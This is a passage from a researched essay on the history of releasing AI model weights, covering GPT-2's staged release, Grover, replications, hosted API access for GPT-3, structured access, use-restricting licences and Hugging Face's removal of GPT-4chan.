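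Zelikman also did not think that people could adapt to fake text as they had to fake photographs, because people use photographs mostly to support what someone has told them in words. Websites could verify every user, but that would threaten anonymity. Users could listen only to people they trusted, but that would formalise echo chambers. They could also write at greater length, but a better model would soon imitate longer text.

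Zelikman nevertheless expected a copy to be online within a few months, and he noted that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from GPT-2 could train their own. He defended withholding GPT-2 because it gave lawmakers some opportunity to respond. He would have supported a fixed delay if he had believed that the law and the AI community would deal with the implications within a known time. He did not, so he preferred that OpenAI simply withhold the model, which he thought put more pressure on legislators. Hugh Zhang also expected a copy, but he and Zelikman disagreed about whether anybody would use the time before it appeared.

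### Grover and the defenders' need for weights

The most concrete argument for publication came from a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that had built its own fake-news generator. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, which has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in the same sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Grover can write an article from a headline and invent the author. When it rewrote articles from propaganda sites, paid readers rated the new versions more trustworthy than the originals, 2.42 against 2.19 out of 3.

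Zellers and colleagues then trained several models to distinguish Grover's articles from human ones, giving each 5,000 of Grover's articles as examples. A version of Grover adapted for detection was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of the other models. The group concluded that the best defence against a strong generator is the generator itself, so researchers should publish strong generators.

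The test favoured the defender, because the detector began from a snapshot of the same training run that produced the generator, taken after 700,000 steps instead of 800,000. Zellers and colleagues used the earlier snapshot to reduce the overlap between the two, but the 92% figure is still for a defender who has almost exactly the attacker's model. Rowan Zellers also reported, in *Why We Released Grover* (2019), that Grover recognised news articles written by GPT-2 with 96% accuracy without any training on GPT-2's output. That helps defenders but weakens the case for publishing every generator, because a developer has less reason to publish a model if a strong public model can already detect its output.

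In that article, also in The Gradient, Zellers gave three reasons for releasing Grover: current models were too clumsy to do much damage, copying them was easy, and research needed them. The largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist would probably build something bigger. He rejected the idea of giving researchers query access without the weights, because it would either fail to stop misuse or hamper work on defences.

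Even so, Zellers's group at first published only the smaller versions, in June 2019, and offered the largest to researchers who applied. More than 30 teams had received it by the time he wrote. He disliked the procedure because it was time-consuming and followed rules his group had made up on its own. However, the detection result strictly requires only that defenders have the model, and the procedure gave defenders the model without making it public.

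On 17 September the group dropped the application form. It explained in a note on GitHub (2019) that several months had passed and other developers had published large language models, so a full release could do little harm. OpenAI made a similar observation about larger models in November, when it published its own 1.5B version. Each developer could truthfully cite the others' releases, so the baseline now rose with every release, not only OpenAI's.

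### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. Leahy had never worked with this kind of model before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he estimated that he had worked on it for about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and spent €600–800 of his own money. Google provided the expensive computing for free through a programme that lends its AI processors to researchers.

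The copy turned out to be poor. Leahy admitted that he had made beginner's mistakes in evaluating it, and OpenAI helped him measure it properly. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses among at each step, so lower is better. He published the results on three standard tests in *Addendum* (2019).

| Perplexity | GPT-2 (1.5B) | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
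| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict a word from a long passage. According to Zelikman, OpenAI had put the best score before GPT-2 at 99, so Leahy's copy was worse than the systems that GPT-2 had replaced. Leahy doubted that its text generation was as dangerous as that of the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February.

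A week after the announcement, he decided to keep the weights private. He thought that someone might use his copy as a starting point to train a better model for less money. His larger reason concerned future AI systems more than GPT-2. He had come to believe that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous and that researchers needed shared safety norms before then. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI employees had not changed his mind about releasing the weights, but further discussion did, especially with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. He wrote that researchers should be able to postpone a release without ridicule, even if their worries later proved wrong. Publishing his copy would have undermined that message.

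Leahy knew that withholding this model protected almost nobody. He was trying to make it more normal for the next person with a better copy to withhold theirs.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the opposite choice that August and released their 1.5B copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues valued the cloud computing at about $50,000, the same as Howard's first estimate. Google again provided the computing. Gokaslan and Cohen had no previous experience with language modelling. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. The results were not identical because OpenAI had published neither its training data nor the details of how it had cleaned them. They had tried several times to get clarification from the GPT-2 researchers, without success.

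Gokaslan and colleagues justified publication by arguing that OpenAI's delay relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that their own work showed a great many people could copy it. They also cited the Grover results as evidence that large models are the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

The Brown graduate students also published their dataset, a reconstruction of OpenAI's collection of pages linked from Reddit. It stayed in use longer than the model it was built for, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported close to 500,000 downloads a month.

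Leahy had more computing power than OpenAI, by his own account, but still failed to match its model, partly because he had to guess at settings that OpenAI's paper left out. Gokaslan and Cohen built on Grover's published code and kept most of its settings. What OpenAI withheld therefore mattered less once another group had published something similar. A public copy of comparable quality appeared about six months after OpenAI's announcement, which fits Howard's forecast of at least a couple of months.

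### Early statements that a release is permanent

While researchers argued over GPT-2, a smaller number of people wrote about publication rules in general. Several of them mentioned the permanence of release, in quite different ways.

In early March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI, co-hosted a dinner with OpenAI at which guests played the review panel of an imaginary company. They had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model for an invented breakthrough that criminals might also want. The breakthroughs included realistic video generation and automatic discovery of software flaws.

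Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley reported in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the panels thought it might be unrealistic for one organisation to prevent publication altogether, since other laboratories would be making similar progress. The panels suggested that the organisation treat a refusal to publish as a delay of a few months or years and ask what protection people could build in that time. In a survey of 20 researchers after the dinner, one group still favoured openness in almost all cases, another favoured review before publication, and a third favoured sharing within trusted circles.

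Leibowicz and colleagues came close to the irreversibility claim only once, when discussing projects likely to have serious bad consequences. They wrote that avoiding such a project might be better than finishing it and having to withhold it, or facing the task of "putting the genie back in the bottle". The phrase implies that this task is impossible, but they used it to recommend caution in choosing and designing projects, and drew no conclusion about publishing weights as opposed to a paper.

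In July, Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge stated the claim directly in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (2019), a paper on artificial images, audio, video and text. They first described three kinds of information hazards, the risks that arise when knowledge spreads, adapting Nick Bostrom's classification.

- A product hazard is software that people can use for harm directly. It mainly helps people with little technical skill or only a weak motive, such as those who hack for fun.
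- A data hazard is detailed information or output that makes harm easier, such as blueprints, code or a trained model. It helps people who have some skill but no first-rate researchers.
- An attention hazard is research that draws notice to a harmful possibility, and it helps people who had not thought of it.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, warning the public about voice cloning may be the only way to make telephone companies act, but fraudsters also learn from the warning that voice cloning works. OpenAI had already suspected that its warning about GPT-2 had this effect.

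Ovadya and Whittlestone next described three stages by which a capability turns into regular misuse, using voice cloning as the example. The first is awareness, in which a fraudster has to realise that a cloned voice would help and may have to convince a superior. The second is deployment, which requires skilled people, a way to reproduce the research from what its developers have published, and a way around built-in limits such as a consent check. Deployment is easier if the tool fits into an existing telephone scam, and easier still where callers can fake their numbers. The third is sustained use, which depends on whether the method pays and whether the fraudsters can tell that it does.

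A technology at the end of this path, easy to use and profitable to misuse, is much harder to deal with than one near the start. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the access ratchet, after the mechanism that turns in only one direction, and added in brackets that "increased access to technology cannot generally be undone". Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the account of the March dinner contains a statement this explicit. Someone may well have written it down earlier, since the idea is simple.

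They applied the ratchet to a common argument for openness, that a capability must be safe because nobody has misused it yet. The lack of misuse is weak evidence of safety unless we know where the capability stands on the path. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions on video, had existed for three years, but fraudsters had made little use of it because no one had turned it into a simple product and its developers had not shared their code.

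The ratchet is broader than the claim that developers cannot recall published weights. Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote about access to technology, including ideas, skills and finished products, and did not mention copying files. One of their examples of a barrier falling was the appearance of websites that let anyone generate a realistic face. The operator of such a website can switch it off, though the technique remains known. Published weights fit the metaphor better than the websites do, because people can use them without reproducing the research and no operator can withdraw them. The word "generally" also allows exceptions to the ratchet.

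They also did not draw the conclusion that later writers would. They said that they were not arguing for any specific approach to release, and instead described several options. A laboratory could vary what it publishes, from an idea alone to a working system, and who receives it. It could also vary the timing by fixing a date, reviewing the risk every two months, or waiting for an event such as somebody else's replication. The obstacles they listed included the "defector problem", in which some groups agree to hold back and another publishes and gains an advantage. They connected the ratchet with delay only in a footnote, where they said that later publication could slow it down, perhaps long enough for society to strengthen its defences against disinformation.

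In their next paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) did not state that publication is permanent. They began from the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, which supports both restricting dangerous research and keeping research open to all. They attributed most of the dispute to differing beliefs about the risks, about whether restrictions work, and about how dangerous future systems will be. In their account, people who doubt that restrictions work think another group will probably build and release the technology, while those who trust restrictions think a delay gives others time to prepare.

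The fullest statement of the argument in 2019 was *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof 2019), published on the legal website Lawfare on 24 October. Rebecca Crootof, then a law professor at the University of Richmond, observed that researchers can always release their work later but that "once released, it cannot be reined in". She added that nobody can predict how people will adapt or misuse AI. She thought that this uncertainty and the irreversibility of release together suggest favouring nondisclosure.

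Crootof put this outline of the irreversibility argument under the heading "Pandora's Box Paralysis" and objected to it in the same sentence. She argued that a researcher who strictly follows the precautionary principle will never publish anything, because some unknown misuse is always possible, and that society will lose the benefits.

Crootof proposed weighing ten factors, including who might suffer, how likely the harm is, and what people lose if the work stays private. One factor, "Permanence", concerns whether the harm would last, not whether a publisher can withdraw the work. A leaked address, for example, can do only brief harm even if the leak is permanent. She wrote about research in general, as Ovadya and Whittlestone had, so her argument on its own gives no reason to treat weights more strictly than papers.

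### What a delay can achieve

If another group will soon publish an equivalent model, a developer who withholds one only delays the release of such a model. This replication objection limits what the first developer can achieve by withholding, but it is consistent with the irreversibility claim, since the other group's release is just as permanent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of public use brings expected benefits of 9 and expected harm of 7, and that a copy will appear six months from now. Withholding the model until then forgoes a net benefit of 6 × (9 − 7) = 12. If nobody uses the six months to prepare, nothing offsets that loss. If people use them to build defences that cut the later harm by a tenth, the defences prevent 0.7 of harm a month, which offsets the loss after about 17 months of use. Irreversibility slightly strengthens the case for delay here, because a model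 that stays in circulation gives the defences longer to reduce harm, provided they still work and people still use the model.

The developer also loses most of the benefit of waiting to decide whether to release. If OpenAI had discovered in July 2019 that the 1.5B model was dangerous, it could have kept its own weights private, but it had no power over the students at Brown. The discovery would have helped only if it had persuaded them not to release theirs, or had given platforms and governments a reason to prepare.

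In computer security, a delay gives the company that made the software time to write a patch. Leibowicz and colleagues pointed out that the comparison is imperfect because very few security flaws are as widespread and structural as the arrival of synthetic video. Nor could any single company repair the public's trust in written text. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore told organisations to ask how much time the defence needs and whether a few central bodies could build it after a private warning. Those questions have reasonable answers for social media platforms that want detectors. The legislation Zelikman hoped for would be much harder to complete in six months.

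In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that the delay had been counterproductive because withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. His point applies more to secrecy than to delay itself, since a developer can give defenders the model before the public, as the Grover group did with 30 teams and OpenAI did with only four partners. The developer then has to choose which defenders get access.

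The replication objection also assumes that the other group will publish, but in 2019 not everyone who could replicate a model was willing to publish it. Solaiman and colleagues named two student replications, only one of which was published. The choice depended partly on custom, which was changing. Crootof noted that Hugging Face had limited the release of a chatbot and that AI21 Labs had released a text generator of only 345 million parameters, the size of the GPT-2 and Grover models already public.

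When few groups can replicate a model, a norm against publishing the weights can greatly reduce the chance that they are released. After one group publishes them, anyone can copy the file. If five groups can replicate the model and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 67%. A norm that lowers each group's chance to 5% reduces this to 23%. But if training becomes cheaper and 20 groups can replicate the model, the chance rises to 64% even with the norm.

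The best defence of Leahy's decision, and of the later stages of OpenAI's release, is probably that they might set a precedent. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, which was so easy to replicate, but might be useful as a precedent. A precedent would have value only if later models were more dangerous and harder to copy than GPT-2, which nobody could know in 2019.

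In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, chief executive Sam Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. The email became public through a lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reproduces it.

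## 2020 to 2022: Hosted access is offered as the release that can be revoked

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2. This time it released no weights, even for a small version. On 11 June it instead opened an API that let approved customers send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and receive a continuation.

### Why OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its servers

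When it announced the API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the model. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have used the weights, whereas an API would also serve small businesses. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily. It could not predict what people would do with the models, so it thought it safer to widen access gradually than to open-source a model where "access cannot be adjusted" if people find harmful uses for it. The page was updated in September 2020, but that sentence was already there on launch day, when VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quoted it.

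OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 had relied on this premise without stating it. In the 2020 sentence, OpenAI combined two claims, that harmful uses are hard to foresee and that a published model cannot be adjusted when they appear. It concluded, on grounds of option value, that the choice should be kept open until more is known. Crootof had outlined similar reasoning eight months earlier and objected that a researcher who followed it strictly would never publish anything. The API partly met her objection, since people could use GPT-3 while OpenAI learned about it.

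The commercial motive was equally clear. VentureBeat put the cost of training GPT-3 at more than $12 million, well above the $4.6 million minimum that Seger and colleagues cite. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld a text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one. All three of OpenAI's reasons favored hosted access, so we cannot tell from the announcement how much each one mattered.

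How OpenAI acted when safety and revenue conflicted is better evidence, and it is mixed. OpenAI began with a private beta and reviewed every application before it went live, which must have slowed sales. But in September 2020 it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, according to a forum post about how OpenAI should communicate the API's commercial results. By the time of Altman's 2022 email, OpenAI had watched people use GPT-3 for two years, so it may have had good reason to worry less about publishing a model of that class, but Altman's argument in the email was about competition.

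### What a host can take back

Before a customer's product went live, OpenAI's reviewers asked how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI considered it especially risky to let anybody generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It preferred products that limited the topic or the length of the output, or that kept a person in the loop. It ended access for customers whose products caused harm, such as harassment or spam, or did too little to stop users from causing it. It expected to revise the list of permitted uses with experience, and it kept upgrading the models behind the API. It could make these changes without its customers' cooperation, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

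However, a host cannot recall what the model has already written. If a customer generated and posted 10,000 fake reviews before OpenAI closed the account, the reviews would still be online. The host also has to notice the misuse, which is hard because a request for a polite email to a bank's customers looks much the same whether it comes from the bank or a fraudster.

Hosting does not fully prevent copying either. Users can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which researchers call model stealing. They can also learn things the developer has not disclosed. Solaiman records that EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, used its public testing software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API. A developer can make stealing slower and more expensive by limiting how many queries each account may send. But once somebody has trained a good imitation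 and published its weights, closing the account has no effect on the copy.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Hosting is worth the trouble only if publishing a model would do some harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers more than defenders. They left out the other benefits of open science and said their framework should be only one input to a decision.

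Shevlane and Dafoe considered whether attackers would get the published knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another, and whether they could use it. The people who gain most from a publication are therefore skilled enough to apply it but not to produce it. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of ability the Goldilocks zone, and it differs for each part of a publication. A new scientific idea helps experts who had nearly reached it, while code helps people who could not have written it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford the training, and they help more when training takes more computing.

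Defenders may also have the knowledge already, or be unable to use it. The effect of publication also depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere. These conditions are favourable for software flaws, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. By contrast, when a researcher described in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems. Shevlane and Dafoe give uranium enrichment as an extreme case. Publishing the method in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs but would not have helped anyone survive them, since a centrifuge design is no use for building a bunker.

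Many people who wanted GPT-2 published had borrowed their arguments from computer security. Gokaslan, for example, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay disclosure for only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are on average harder to patch than software, though they expected many misuses to have some remedy. Criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's useful and very old habit of recognising each other by voice. Detecting such a fake might require surveillance of ordinary calls. The Grover group had also found that filtering the generator's output through its detector left articles that were harder to detect, until the detector had trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant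 fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

Irreversibility is not one of their factors, but their comparison helps explain when it matters. Disclosing a software flaw is as permanent as releasing weights. Security researchers accept this because the published knowledge is useless against a patched machine. Permanence does little harm after the first few weeks if defenders can close the weakness, but otherwise the release keeps helping attackers for as long as the method works.

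Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the replication objection more firmly than most. They thought that even if another group will soon publish the same result, a researcher should disregard this and ask which decision would be best if the whole field adopted it. That is sensible advice for people trying to establish a norm. But a developer who follows it, knowing that a rival will publish next month anyway, gives up the benefits of release and protects nobody, unless the next rival follows the developer's example.

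### From publishing research to controlling use

Most of this discussion still concerned scientific papers, as did the main attempt to turn it into rules, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Its six recommendations address three groups. Researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and routinely discuss those consequences. Research leaders should review risks earlier and praise people who point them out. Conferences and journals should assess how seriously a paper addresses its consequences and send risky papers to a separate panel, which could ask for redactions, a staged release or code restricted to vetted people. The Partnership wanted such restrictions only in rare cases.

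Some of the six recommendations bear on whether a release can be undone, though none depends on it. Reporting the computing power used would show readers how expensive a model is to replicate, which would help them estimate how long it would stay scarce if withheld. The Partnership also advised researchers to concentrate on the capability their own paper adds, an early form of the idea of marginal risk. It acknowledged that a small improvement might still push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and left such cases to the separate panel.

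In a guide for researchers, Partnership on AI also listed ways to delay or limit a release, much like those that Ovadya and Whittlestone had described in 2019. Researchers could keep credit for a delayed discovery by publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code that later proves the text existed when the hash was published. The guide suggested offering an API instead of the system itself, so that developers could apply controls such as limits on the number of requests.

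Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) put hosted access at the centre of a different theory. Shevlane objected that the debate on publication norms kept asking which information to share and which to conceal. A file of weights is information that people can inspect and copy, but on a suitable computer it is also a tool that writes essays or sorts posts. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to reproduce it. Shevlane wanted developers to ask how to structure access to the technology.

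His main argument was that withholding information is too imprecise to separate good uses from bad ones. It works for facts such as medical records, where a doctor can disclose one item and keep the rest private, but people who know enough to use a technology well usually know enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to generate text. Some users then couldn't generate any, while others found substitute code online and had a working chatbot.

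Shevlane added two more difficulties. Recipients can pass information on, so a developer who gives the file only to trusted people cannot be sure that it stays with them. The developer also cannot revoke information after sharing it. He considered this serious because a technology's effects are hard to forecast and can change after release, for example when a complementary technology appears or more people become inclined to misuse it.

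Irreversibility therefore supports Shevlane's argument but is not essential to it. Even if developers could recall weights, open release would let anyone use the model for any purpose until the recall. Shevlane also wanted finer control than all-or-nothing access. A host can withdraw one harmful capability and leave the others available, or allow a hospital to do something that it forbids to an anonymous account.

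Structured access requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, such as leaving a dangerous skill out of the model's training, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Without them, safe design achieves little, since someone with the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer had prevented.

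Shevlane used the example of a mathematics chatbot built on GPT-3 to show how the layers work together. The application places each question below a few sample exchanges, including one in which the chatbot declines to answer a question about an election. GPT-3 continues the pattern and may decline other off-topic questions too. If the developer later removes the samples to offer a general chatbot, OpenAI can see the changed prompts and intervene.

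By this account, GPT-2 was not an example of structured access. OpenAI chose which files to disclose and when, and the smaller models were worse at everything, not just at the risky tasks. After each stage of the release, OpenAI had no more control over the published model than anyone else.

Costs help to explain why attention turned to the weights. In 2019, GPT-2 could be reproduced with about $50,000 of computing, so withholding the weights excluded few determined groups, and it was reasonable to debate the release of the paper, code and dataset as well. Reproducing GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, which hardly any reader of its public paper could afford. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for people who could use a release but could not produce the same thing themselves. For GPT-3's weights, that zone had grown to include most of the world's programmers, although many would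 have had to rent equipment to run the model because it needed over 350 gigabytes of memory.

### Who should decide

A developer that can revoke access has power over everyone who relies on that access, and Shevlane acknowledged that structured access seems to centralise power in companies that have a commercial stake in what they decide. He suggested that governments could set rules for access, as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or that an independent body could host models from many developers and decide who may use which capabilities. Such a platform would also help university laboratories that cannot afford to host their own models.

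He also doubted that publishing a model distributes power. Its users can do as they like with the technology, but they have no say over what others do with it. Some tools also mainly strengthen people who already have authority. For example, if everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still make the arrests. The argument works well for surveillance software, which an employee can hardly use against an employer, but it is less convincing for a general language model, which a small company or a local newspaper can use as easily as a ministry can.

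*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, addresses a narrower problem, which is how to choose the outsiders who test a model before its full release. If the developer chooses them, it can favour its friends, and testers may keep quiet about embarrassing results for fear of losing access. The Stanford group therefore suggested that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors choose testers from a range of disciplines and parts of society. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a review board to develop shared norms for giving outside researchers access to data, code and models.

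Either board could make decisions fairer without making a release easier to reverse. The history of biology also suggests that advisory boards can be weak. An American biosecurity board once recommended that researchers redact parts of a study, then changed its position after they revised the manuscript. As the Partnership on AI observed, nobody learned whether the researchers would have followed the recommendation.

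Developers had adopted many of these arrangements by February 2023, when Solaiman, who had moved to Hugging Face, published her six-level scale. She distinguished between access to the model, to materials that help outsiders assess its risks, such as documentation and test results, and to materials that help them replicate it, such as training code. She found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters had mostly been open, while larger ones, especially from big companies, had tended to be closed since GPT-2's staged release.

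Solaiman notes that a developer who both hosts a model and approves its users can revoke their access. If a user shares a password, the developer can close the account, but it cannot withdraw access once an approved user has passed on a downloaded file.

The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If each approved researcher independently has a 1% chance of passing the file on, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with ten researchers and 63% with a hundred. Gated downloads therefore work best when few people receive the file, but a developer who wants broad outside scrutiny needs many. (Leaks of the image generator Stable Diffusion and Meta's language model LLaMA soon put such arrangements to the test.)

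### The case for publishing large models anyway

The Stanford group proposed a board for the early stages but favoured release overall. It argued that institutions able to run serious disinformation or cyberwarfare could probably build their own models, so the harm they might do should not weigh heavily against publication. It expected people who could use a released model but not build one to cause harm through spam, abuse, fake reviews and cheating in tests, but it judged that the benefits of release were greater. Independent auditors could find faults that the developer had missed, and speakers of languages that companies neglected could adapt a model trained mainly on other languages.

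These less well-resourced wrongdoers are the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, so the Stanford group and the pair largely agreed about whom publication helps. They disagreed about how much damage those people could do. The Stanford judgement is plausible for the models of 2021, but it depends on which harms are listed and would not apply to a model that could help an amateur do something much worse than write fake reviews.

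EleutherAI acted on a similar view. It published its GPT-Neo and GPT-J models and the dataset used to train them, the Pile, and later GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a co-founder who had withheld his replication of GPT-2 in 2019, defended EleutherAI's releases in 2021. He argued that safety researchers outside the big companies needed large models to study, and that a wealthy wrongdoer could already train one.

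Shevlane would reply to the research argument that a host can allow deeper study without releasing the weights. A researcher could upload a program that analyses the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and send back the results. That would meet much of the need if developers offered it. In 2020, however, OpenAI's academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants and was starting with a very limited number of researchers, so most people who wanted to study GPT-3 had to use EleutherAI's smaller models or go without.

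Meta went further in May 2022 with OPT-175B, which was about the size of GPT-3. Meta complained that outsiders could use a few large models through APIs but could not examine their weights, which made the models hard to study. It gave the weights of OPT-175B to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use, and published smaller versions openly. The arrangement resembled OpenAI's 2019 partnerships, but recipients ran the full model themselves, and Meta hoped to have far more recipients.

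In July 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM. Over 30 working groups divided the tasks, from assembling the training data to measuring the carbon footprint. They aimed to build a multilingual model in public view. Anyone could download BLOOM, but its licence restricted how they could use it.

### What a licence can restore

BLOOM's licence is a Responsible AI License (RAIL), the type also used for Stable Diffusion. Ordinary open-source licences let people use software for any purpose, but a RAIL restricts how they may use the model and leaves its owner to pursue anyone who breaks the terms. Solaiman calls licences enforceable but notes that enforcement takes time and money, and that nobody can fully monitor how people use a model they have downloaded.

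The licence therefore gives back a legal right without the practical means that a host would have to exercise it.

| What the developer can do after release | Hosted access | Weights sent to approved applicants | Public weights with a use-restricting licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Yes | No | No |
| Stop one user | Close the account | Take legal action | Take legal action, if it can identify the user |
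| Correct the model | Replace it for everyone | Send a new file and ask recipients to switch | Publish a new file |
| Withdraw the model | Yes, apart from existing outputs and imitations | No | No |

Legal action is still useful against people the developer can find. Ordinary computers cannot run a model as large as BLOOM, so most people would have to use it through a company that can, and the developer could find many of these companies. If one of them tolerated forbidden uses, the developer could threaten to sue it. This control depends on the model's size as much as on the licence, and it weakens as hardware improves or as people train smaller models to imitate the large one.

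Technical locks would restore more of the developer's control. Shevlane describes training a model to perform well only with a secret key, which could be stored in protected hardware. He also describes licence keys that expire. With such keys, a developer could in theory end access to a model on someone else's machine. Another method makes a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it. He nevertheless considers control over local copies "an uphill struggle" and cannot rule out that a determined attacker would recover the model. Researchers also wanted to examine and change the weights of BLOOM and OPT-175B, and a lock that worked would prevent most of that.

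### Changes since Solaiman's scale

Later writers kept the idea of a gradient but divided it further. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, includes charts that rate a model's code, data and weights separately. It also summarises a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, who call release a gradient across several dimensions and encourage policymakers to look for more effective points of control downstream of the model. These more detailed scales describe releases better, but public weights cannot be recalled even if the training data is secret.

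Commey argued in 2026 that withholding weights can delay defenders more than attackers, which makes hosted access seem less clearly cautious than it did in 2020.

OpenAI's practice has changed too. In January 2025 Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology, and that spring it announced plans for an open-weight model, as Fortune (2025) reported. It released the gpt-oss models later that year. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, told Fortune that value was moving from models to the systems that organisations build around them, and that open weights would help OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API. In 2020 revenue and caution had both favoured keeping GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers. By 2025 OpenAI had a commercial reason to publish weights, though it was no more able than in 2020 to adjust access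 to them after release.

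## 2022 and 2023: Leaked and withdrawn models test the claim

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its servers in 2020 partly because it thought that nobody could adjust access to a model after publishing it. From June 2022, several people and companies tried to restrict access to models that were already public. Hugging Face removed a model that its author had published. Weights also leaked from two restricted releases, and Meta sent takedown requests to get its files off the internet.

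### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a language model he called GPT-4chan. The Gradient (2022) recounts that he had fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users express racist and antisemitic views. He then used the model to run bots that posted more than 30,000 messages on the same board in a few days. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could try it on its page.

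Hugging Face first decided to keep the model. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on that page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model post unfiltered. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that the experiment was inappropriate, and that the company had left the files up on condition that the documentation warned about the model's problems and the try-out box was off. Another commenter thought the weights were a greater risk than the box, because a visitor typing into the box gets one passage at a time, while someone with the weights can generate and post huge amounts of text automatically, as Kilcher had just done.

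Hugging Face then rushed out a feature that restricts who can download a model, and applied it to GPT-4chan. By then people had downloaded the weights more than a thousand times. One user, who wanted the model for research, clicked through the new gate and still could not load it. Another replied with a link to a copy on the Internet Archive.

Soon afterwards Hugging Face blocked downloads altogether. In *Conditions for availability*, a second discussion on the page, an employee explained that the company could not find a licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research. Users had already posted links to other copies there, with checksums, short codes for checking that a file matches the original. Another company later wrote in the discussion that it would make extra backups of models that platforms might consider inappropriate.

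Hugging Face withdrew the model, although Kilcher preferred to keep it available. The Gradient counted more than 1,400 downloads before the removal. The block probably reduced the number of people who ran the model afterwards, because they had to know that a copy existed and where to find it. But the download count covers only Hugging Face, so it does not show how many people used the other copies.

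Kilcher based his defence on marginal risk, asking his critics to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. The Gradient replied that GPT-J needed tuning before it would produce such text reliably, and that Kilcher had done this work for everyone and supplied code for running the result on a server, though he had not published the bots. GPT-J and the forum posts were already public, so a competent programmer could have made another GPT-4chan, and the block mattered mainly for people who could run a model but not fine-tune one. This group was fairly large. Vee (2022) observes in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download the model and use it.

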